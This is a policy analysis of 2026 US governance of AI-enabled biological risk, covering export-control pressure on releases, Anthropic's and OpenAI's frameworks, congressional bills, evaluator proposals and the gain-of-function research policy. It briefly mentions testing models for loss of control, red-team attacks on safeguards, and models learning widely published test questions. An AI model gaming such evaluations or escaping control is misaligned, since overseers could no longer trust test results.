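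Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said that the government had requested this limit and that it had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one. His reason is that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic by the time OpenAI agreed to the request. He thinks some government action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that a president can now decide in secret, and without authority from Congress, which company may release a model and who gets it first. An administration could use that power to favour a friendly company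 or demand political changes to a model's answers.

Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme an involuntary preapproval regime after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might be good at first but could later include limits on speech.

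Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order creates no licensing requirement and could not lawfully have done so, because the president invoked no statute that would allow it. It adds that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one. This is consistent with Conner's argument, because the pressure he describes came from export law. But export law is also a doubtful basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the administration had cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

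| Instrument | Does it cover biology? | Can it keep a model from the public? |
|---|---|---|
| The order's framework | Not by the order's terms, which refer only to cyber capabilities | No |
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | No |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Possibly | They did for a time, on a disputed legal basis |

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government behaved in June and July, but a poor one of the order itself. Both episodes came before the framework was finished. A better test would be whether officials retaliated against a developer that refused to take part and released a powerful model anyway. Conner's point is that few companies would want to find out.

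For biological risk, the present arrangement is worse than either a clear licensing law or a purely voluntary scheme. If officials believed a model could help with a biological weapon, they might try export controls again, and neither they nor the developer would have a published threshold to go by. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action, set before a crisis. Giving those triggers legal force would take an act of Congress, and members have proposed several bills.

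### How much has to be secret

Keeping the framework secret favours the companies that have seen it, because a smaller company that hasn't cannot prepare a model for the review. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published. Conner lists among the open questions whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect Britain's AI Security Institute.

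The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation wants verifiable evidence to replace trust in the agency, so it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure premises, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since no public criteria exist.

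This would be an improvement, but these centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. An extra assessor would also need time, and the review lasts at most 30 days.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that are widely distributed. A published benchmark would soon stop being a useful measure, and in biology, detailed questions and results could also give an attacker ideas. The Congressional Research Service warns that the details gathered could attract malicious actors, which is also a drawback of the EU's collection of safety reports.

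The government could keep every test question classified and still publish which kinds of danger it tests for, who makes each decision, how long a review lasts and what a developer should do after a bad result. Publishing those rules would address much of the criticism with little harm to security.

### Whether to add biology

On the day Trump signed the order, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broadly welcomed it but recommended a wider definition of covered frontier models. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), the researcher Theo Bearman argues that the definition should take account of a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and its ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, the government may not see these risks until they materialise. Joe O'Brien adds that the process should include models that companies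 keep for internal use, since a company may hold back its most capable model because it would be dangerous in public hands. The institute also wants a role for qualified outside evaluators, longer access where needed, and clear expectations about how companies will act on the findings before they release a model more widely.

Defenders of a narrow scheme can reply that a limited start is better than none. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point, even though some people may dislike the 30-day window. A wider scheme would demand more from companies that can opt out, and from agencies that have had little time to build even the cyber tests. The NSA specializes in computers and communications, so it is an odd choice to assess virology. And since written tests predict laboratory success poorly, a biological threshold based on them could label many harmless models dangerous.

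These are good reasons not to copy the whole cyber scheme, but they only weakly support leaving biology out. If a high biological score led only to a closer look, a false alarm would take up some staff time and perhaps cause a short delay. CAISI could run the first round of tests under its existing agreements and pass worrying results to the agencies that employ biologists, with the NSA in a supporting role. This would need no new powers, because the order already allows a developer to give access to a covered model and CAISI's agreements can extend to other models.

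A 30-day review could include written tests, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help, and attacks on the model's safeguards, but it would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. If the developer will run the model on its own servers, the attacks on safeguards may be the most useful part of the review, because the developer can still fix a weak safeguard before release. For an open-weight model, the review would have to focus on what the model can do without safeguards.

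## Proposals for binding federal rules on model developers

No federal statute requires developers to test their models for biological risk or lets officials block a release because of bad results. In 2026 a leading developer, members of both parties in Congress and several biosecurity specialists proposed binding rules. Their plans would treat the following hypothetical case very differently. A month before release, a large American developer finds that its new model gives novices substantial help with a known pathogen. The company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, which exceeds every compute threshold in the proposals.

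### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic 2026). Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would probably cover most of the Claude models that fall below the state's threshold.

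Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish and follow a safety framework, issue a system card with each materially more capable model, and report on their overall risk every six months. Under Anthropic's standard for these risk reports, someone who reads only the public version and someone who has all the company's information should reach similar conclusions about the level of risk. That will be hard in biology, because companies often have to redact the details that support their conclusions.

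Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, which would close one gap in California's law, but a foiled biological attack would still not count.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working with an independent evaluator that has no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish a review that includes any disagreements with the developer. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

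Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and lists several options. An agency could act when a developer fails to publish a required document, when the evaluator is unqualified, has a conflict of interest, or gets too little time or access, or when an assessment finds that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. Penalties could range from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To limit the agency's power, Anthropic suggests barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk or requiring it to go to court for every remedy.

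If a model posed a biological danger, the company would have to assess the danger and disclose it in a system card, but it could add safeguards and release the model on schedule. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report and does not approve each model, so the agency would normally step in after release, which would be too late for an open-weight model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime, but the FAA certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers.

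The second half of the framework aims to prepare society for an attack, whatever its source. Anthropic argues that a pathogen copies itself and spreads, so a small breach can grow without further effort by the attacker. It wants enforceable safety rules for privately funded laboratories, monitoring that can detect an outbreak without knowing which pathogen to look for, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in critical buildings, and more research on antivirals that work against many viruses. Governments would pay for most of these measures, and several would take years to put in place.

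### What Anthropic gains from rules it helps to write

A company that already tests its models and publishes the results would have little new to do under this framework, while a less careful rival would have to catch up. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, a reputation for managing risk could also build investors' confidence before a possible share listing. Anthropic also sells access to closed models. A rule that takes working safeguards into account is easier for such a company to satisfy than for an open-weight developer, whose users can remove the safeguards.

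Predictable treatment by the government is also valuable. Two days after the framework came out, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models. According to SecureBio's August 2026 essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable. Under the framework, an agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get quick court review.

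The framework does not discuss Anthropic's motives, but some of its terms bear on them. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, and no developer could get better or worse treatment for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a "rigorous" federal one. These terms would place some burden on Anthropic, and the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt the small firms that such rules usually hurt most.

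That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups, but a weaker one to the worry that companies will set the standard for themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the strictest failed. A sceptic should object most to the option that bars the agency from acting on its own assessment, since it leaves the judgment of risk to the developer and an evaluator the developer has engaged. An agency with competent biologists should be able to act when it disagrees with both.

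OpenAI's rival plan, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, stays closer to existing law. OpenAI asks Congress to adopt the core provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as a national standard. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI specifies the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds or assessors on which everything else depends. Anthropic says more about assessors, but it too concedes that independent evaluation is not yet a mature field.

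### The bills of the 2025–26 Congress

Two of the bills most often mentioned in connection with AI and biology would not require developers to make their models safe. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in February, would give CAISI a statutory basis and a mission to help develop voluntary best practices. One of the centre's many functions would be "examining" safeguards against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. CAISI would work from public information or whatever companies volunteered.

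The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4363, would require the next update of the government's biodefence threat assessment to analyse the risks of engineering biology, including the misuse of "methods, tools, or information". The bill does not mention AI, but that phrase is broad enough to cover AI models. Agencies would have to find the gaps in current rules and propose detailed legislation. They would also have to consult researchers who have taken no federal money for five years and so are not bound by funding conditions.

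Neither bill would do anything about the hypothetical model. If the company told anyone about it, CAISI might use what it learned in future guidance, and the threat assessment might include it.

| Proposal | Duty on developers | Agency | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | None in its provision on weapons | CAISI | None in that provision | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |
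| S. 4363 | None | Agencies responsible for biodefence | None | Referred to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, April 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Take part in government testing and hand over code, data and weights on request | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | Publish risk assessments; larger developers also need audits or continuous outside assessment | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |
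| Senate leaders' draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Under negotiation | Not public | No text published when the talks became known in September 2026 |

All four bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, unless the current one passes them in its last weeks. Members would have to reintroduce any that lapse. The Senate draft has not been formally introduced, but its negotiators will also have to start again in a Senate with new members.

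**Compulsory testing.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, would carry out classified tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, checking for dangers such as loss of control and "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations or other adversaries of the government. The bill does not name biology, but tests for weaponisation would almost certainly have to cover it.

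The bill would ban anyone from releasing a covered model, including as open source, without taking part in the testing. It sets no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly could still release it without penalty once the department had tested it and given the company a formal report on its risks. A developer that refused the test would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill's sponsors present this as a way to collect evidence before Congress decides on permanent oversight. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the mandatory disclosure and the fine a de facto regulatory scheme that is certain to grow into active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money. The potential for growth is explicit in the bill, which orders the department to recommend a permanent framework, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The lack of money is the more serious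 problem, because good biological testing needs specialists, and a programme without them would produce little of the evidence that the sponsors want.

**Licensed verifiers and emergency orders.** The FRONTIER Act goes furthest of the bills that members have introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead a group of six sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

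1. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model and reports serious incidents.
2. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a risk framework, undergoes an annual audit and reports catastrophic risks from its models, including from internal use.
3. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, which can see unredacted records at any time.

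Under the bill, a verifier that finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for 45 days on a provisional finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the bill would probably rule out a repeat of the June 2026 export controls.

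Of the four bills, only this one would let an official block the hypothetical model's release because of its capabilities. The company would have to report the danger, and the Secretary could act without waiting for a verifier. It is less certain that the Secretary would act. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", which could cover a release a month away, but the company would argue that its safeguards had removed the danger.

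Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers would accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This standard can omit safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes. A further safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but it would not be required because the model already passes. A better standard would require developers to take every precaution worth its cost. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the probability that a model will contribute to such an outbreak, so two honest verifiers could also reach opposite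 verdicts on the same model.

A second weakness of the bill is that officials could raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though most of the Claude models of 2026 already fall below it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could fall outside both federal and state rules.

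The sponsors improved the bill after criticism of their first draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the June version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser praised its auditing rules and narrower override of state laws but asked for more changes.

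Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm to others, and let the government block models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz named biological and nuclear threats as the subject of the talks. If the blocking power did not require an imminent threat, it would fit the hypothetical case better than an emergency order. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed over who should run the tests.

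### Evaluators, triggers and liability

SecureBio thinks officials deciding whether to allow a model's release will need better information than any company now has to provide. Some developers already let outsiders test their models, but the developers often set the scope of the tests and don't have to act on the results. SecureBio proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of every model that the federal government buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio carries out such evaluations, so it stands to benefit from demand for them.

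This plan works through government purchasing, so a developer that sells nothing to the government could decline to take part. An evaluator would probably confirm the finding about the hypothetical model. If the company ignored the result, it would risk losing federal customers and its legal protection, but no one could order it to stop. SecureBio also wants developers to keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default, which would reduce the danger more directly than another test. It does not say who should declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold or what should happen next.

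Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants the government to settle such questions in advance. In 2023 a strain of bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and the local data showed no unusual number of cases. The agreed trigger prevented a false alarm, and it would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

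For AI, Panjabi proposes watching for three developments:

- A person without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment. He pairs this with independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA seller or runs it through an automated laboratory. He pairs this with watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems.
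- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs this with wider screening by DNA sellers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines.

The hypothetical model may set off the first of these triggers, but the action paired with it is the same kind of testing that revealed the problem, which leaves the next step unspecified. Most of his actions are precautions that should already be in place. His principle is sound, but a useful trigger for this case would specify a measurable result and a consequence. For example, an agency might rule that if a model raises novices' scores on a standard test by a set amount, the developer must withhold the relevant abilities until an outside evaluator has checked the safeguards. The developer and the agency would then know what to do before either had a commercial or political reason to argue about it.

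*Deterrence by Resilience*, the study by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center, combines several of these instruments in a proposed federal framework. The framework would cover AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds for compute, biological capability or both. Developers would have to evaluate models before release, monitor misuse afterwards and report incidents. A body such as CAISI would set the testing standards. The developer of the hypothetical model would therefore have to evaluate it, but the recommendation does not specify which results should prevent its release. A biological threshold could also cover specialised biology models, which every proposal based on 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would probably miss.

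To make the duties more attractive, the study proposes rewarding companies that adopt independent audits and strong testing with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and liability safe harbours, which limit their exposure to lawsuits. Anthropic disagrees with both SecureBio and the Harvard study about safe harbours. The argument for a safe harbour is that without one, a company's own tests can become evidence against it, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. The objection is that a company with guaranteed protection has little reason to do more than the minimum. SecureBio's proposal to make protection depend on fixing the problems that tests find would answer part of this objection. The protection should still lapse if a company conceals a result or departs from its promised safeguards.

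Developers face some liability even without a new statute. If the company released the hypothetical model and someone used it in an attack, the company's test results would help victims argue that the harm was foreseeable. They would still have to prove that the model's help mattered and that the attacker's crime did not relieve the company of responsibility. No developer could pay for a pandemic that did a trillion dollars of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the worst harms. Compulsory insurance would help cover moderate losses but not a catastrophe on that scale.

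The study also has an appendix on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it to impose the reporting duty in his 2023 order. An administration could use the same power to demand the results for the hypothetical model without waiting for Congress. The act is a less convincing basis for stopping a release, because its main powers concern supplies, contracts and information. A later president could also drop the requirement, as happened in 2025.

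### Objections on cost, evidence and foreign models

Critics object that binding rules will slow research and favour the richest companies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation often has compliance costs. A separate paper from the Belfer Center warns that overreaching rules could hold back American medicine and AI, but that weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. It proposes that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards against outcomes that the government defines.

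The concern about small developers is a reason to adopt tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act rather than to have no rules. That bill exempts a company from audits if it spends less than $1 billion in three years. S. 2938 is harsher on small developers because it has no revenue or spending test, and it would fine a non-profit laboratory at the same minimum rate as Google. Congress could fix this by adding such a test. The scarcity of qualified evaluators will be harder to fix, because large companies can outbid small ones for their time. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding would help, and would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

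A more serious objection is that the evidence is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service points out that biological designs produced by AI may not work and may pose no real danger, and it lists continuing to rely on the executive branch as an option for Congress. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled weapons, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra still favours several layers of protection now, including restricted access to the most sensitive biological data.

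Requiring tests is justified even if no one has shown that models are dangerous, and the results would provide much of the evidence that doubters want. To block a model, the government should need a demonstrated danger, or at least a strong test result that the developer cannot rebut. Short suspensions with a right to a hearing, as in the FRONTIER Act, are therefore better than open-ended bans. Agreed measurements are also urgent, because a judge can hardly review a finding of "substantial help" if each laboratory defines it differently.

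No federal law, however it is drafted, can fully control access to foreign open-weight models. A law can bind a foreign company that does business in the United States, but if a Chinese developer published a model capable of helping with a biological attack, a would-be attacker in the United States could download it. Strict domestic rules might then reduce the danger very little while making American models less attractive to legitimate users.

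The strength of this objection depends on the gap between the best American models and the best open ones. While there is a gap, rules on the leading developers delay the spread of new abilities and give governments time to prepare. If the gap closed, the rules would mostly protect against misuse of the most convenient products. That would still matter, because not every attacker will find and run an alternative. The objection is a strong argument for the second half of Anthropic's framework, since respirators, outbreak monitoring and checks on DNA orders work the same way whichever model an attacker has used.

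### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, so two of the three senators in the talks will lose their power over the schedule. In the House, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor will be in the majority. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

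President Trump can still veto a bill, and he wants Congress to override state AI laws. The two sides could therefore trade binding duties on developers for a single national standard. Democrats who accept such a deal will have to decide how much state law to give up for federal powers that may go unused, since the president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who would issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

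The new majority will not need the president's consent to investigate. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. From January, a committee could subpoena a developer's biological test results, but it would first have to know which model to ask about.

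## The US policy on high-risk biology research, and its exemption for computer work

Congress has not yet imposed binding rules on AI developers, but the executive branch can set terms for federally funded scientists without a new law. On 20 July 2026 the White House used this power to end federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to an organism that AI helped to design as soon as a scientist proposes to make it, but it places almost no limits on the AI model or the design.

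### From Executive Order 14292 to the 2026 policy

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists use it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But an altered virus that escaped from a laboratory could start an outbreak.

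In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a policy that combined two review systems, one for dual-use research of concern and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also required them to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend other federally funded research of this kind until a new policy was ready.

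The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in June 2025 that it would terminate or suspend affected projects (NIH, 2025). The replacement policy came more than ten months after its deadline.

### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

Research falls under the funding ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

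1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses;
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist prevention or treatment, or making it harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
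6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that disrupts trade.

The second condition keeps the ban from covering much ordinary biology. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any micro-organism that can harm a living thing, and bacteria are living things. The viruses that researchers designed with the Evo models could therefore count as biological agents, even though they infect only bacteria, and changing which bacteria they infect would match the fifth outcome. A federal agency could still fund that work if it posed no serious danger to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

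The policy also creates a looser category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that could produce one of the seven outcomes with similar consequences. Relevant experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An agency may fund such a project only after an independent government body has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the stricter definition.

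Earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for FASEB, a federation of biological societies. Scientists can check a list quickly, but it won't include an organism that an AI model has just designed, so a definition based on consequences suits AI-designed agents better. The disadvantage is that scientists have to predict how dangerous an experiment will be, and the government may disagree with their prediction.

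### Who must assess and report, and what a violation costs

The lead scientist on a proposal must determine whether the work meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. An official at the research institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the work may qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five life-science experts at the institution make an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The government review body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited case.

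If a project develops unexpectedly and may now meet the stricter definition, the scientist must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions must also train their researchers every year.

The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of all negative answers each year, so this check would miss at least three in four wrong answers in a given year. Agencies must also examine the answers on every proposal they are considering. The policy still depends heavily on scientists' honesty and ability to recognise danger in their own work.

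An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Funding agreements will also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements. Five years without federal grants would hurt a university department that depends on them far more than a $1 million fine would hurt a large AI company.

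An institution that takes federal life-science money must assess all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report the potentially dangerous ones every year. The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, with a legislative proposal if agencies lacked the authority. The 2026 policy acknowledges that a complete ban requires a statute and leaves a working group to explore the options.

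Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which has entries up to 16 November, still listed NIH's guidance as pending. Research that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

### Scientists' reactions

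NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described the policy as the first explicit ban on research that can significantly endanger American lives (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services says it will continue to support research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, worries about the policy's wording. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it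 harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government pay for safer facilities and training.

These concerns date from the 2025 order. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* found some of the order's measures promising but warned that it threatened research needed for pandemic preparedness. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts considered the order vague and too broad.

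The projects that officials have already paused give some support to this criticism. About half of the 40 are on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The 2025 order listed nearly the same seven outcomes as the new policy and also required serious consequences for society, so these pauses are the best available evidence of how officials may interpret the new policy. Agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of experiments that do and do not need review. The order told officials to "clearly define the scope of covered research".

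### How the policy treats work on a computer

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that meets either definition and results from computer design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists build models or use them to "design novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves an entity of concern.

Suppose that a university team studies how an influenza virus might escape immunity.

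| What the team does | Treatment under the policy |
|---|---|
| Trains a model to predict which mutations help the virus escape | Not prohibited |
| Uses the model to design new variants on a computer | Not prohibited |
| Has a partner laboratory in a country of concern do either step under the grant | No federal funding |
| Proposes to make one of the variants | Independent review, or a ban if the work meets the stricter definition |
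| Passes the design to a company without federal funding, which makes the variant | The company is encouraged, not required, to apply similar oversight |

The rule on entities of concern covers research in a country of concern and research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. As written, it does not cover a Chinese scientist working in Boston. The computational team has some paperwork even when it works alone, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, and institutions must assess all such research.

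Starting with physical work is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work or may be harmless. Reviewing every design would slow research on medicines and crops without making many people safer. It would also conflict with the administration's plans for AI in science, which include biotechnology as a priority, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

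The exemption is harder to defend once a design or a model leaves the laboratory that produced it. A team can publish either one without doing any physical work, and someone who receives no federal money can then do that work. Under the policy, information can be hazardous, and institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the policy does not require anyone to review a biology model before its release. The government's November rules on DNA orders bind suppliers and customers, but they also place no clear duty on the developers of design tools.

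Experts had identified this gap before the 2026 policy. Their opinion piece on the 2024 policy, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called for government rules on computational tools such as AI and for an extension to privately funded research. The 2026 policy instead has the White House science office convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. It does not give this group a deadline, a duty to publish its findings or the power to restrict a model.

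### Why safeguards for chatbots fit biology models badly

Specialised biology models predict how proteins or mutations behave, or propose new sequences. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they can provide insights that used to take years of experiments. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how the same abilities could help someone redesign a pathogen to escape immunity.

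At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants thought that chatbots mainly make biological knowledge available to more people. Others were more concerned that specialised tools could increase the harm that skilled people can do. Rules designed around novices, including most tests of uplift, are therefore a poor guide to the danger from specialised tools.

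A chatbot's developer can watch for suspicious questions and refuse to answer them. This is harder with a protein model, which receives a sequence or a set of numbers that may look the same whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. The output is also hard to judge, because a new sequence's function may be unknown until someone tests it.

Many of these models are also small, and academic groups release them with open weights, so the developers cannot control how they are used. The group that built one may consist of a few students and a professor, with no security staff and no revenue to pay for any. These obstacles help explain why so few biological AI tools have any safeguards.

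President Biden's 2023 order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower compute threshold for biology models (Peppin et al., 2025). That threshold would probably have covered the largest version of ESM3. No federal rule has replaced it since President Trump cancelled the order.

Restoring the compute threshold would be easy but not enough. It would cover large harmless models and miss a small tool built for one dangerous task. A laboratory can also train an open-weight model further with little extra computation. Compute is more useful here for deciding which models to examine than for measuring how dangerous they are.

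### Whether withholding training data works

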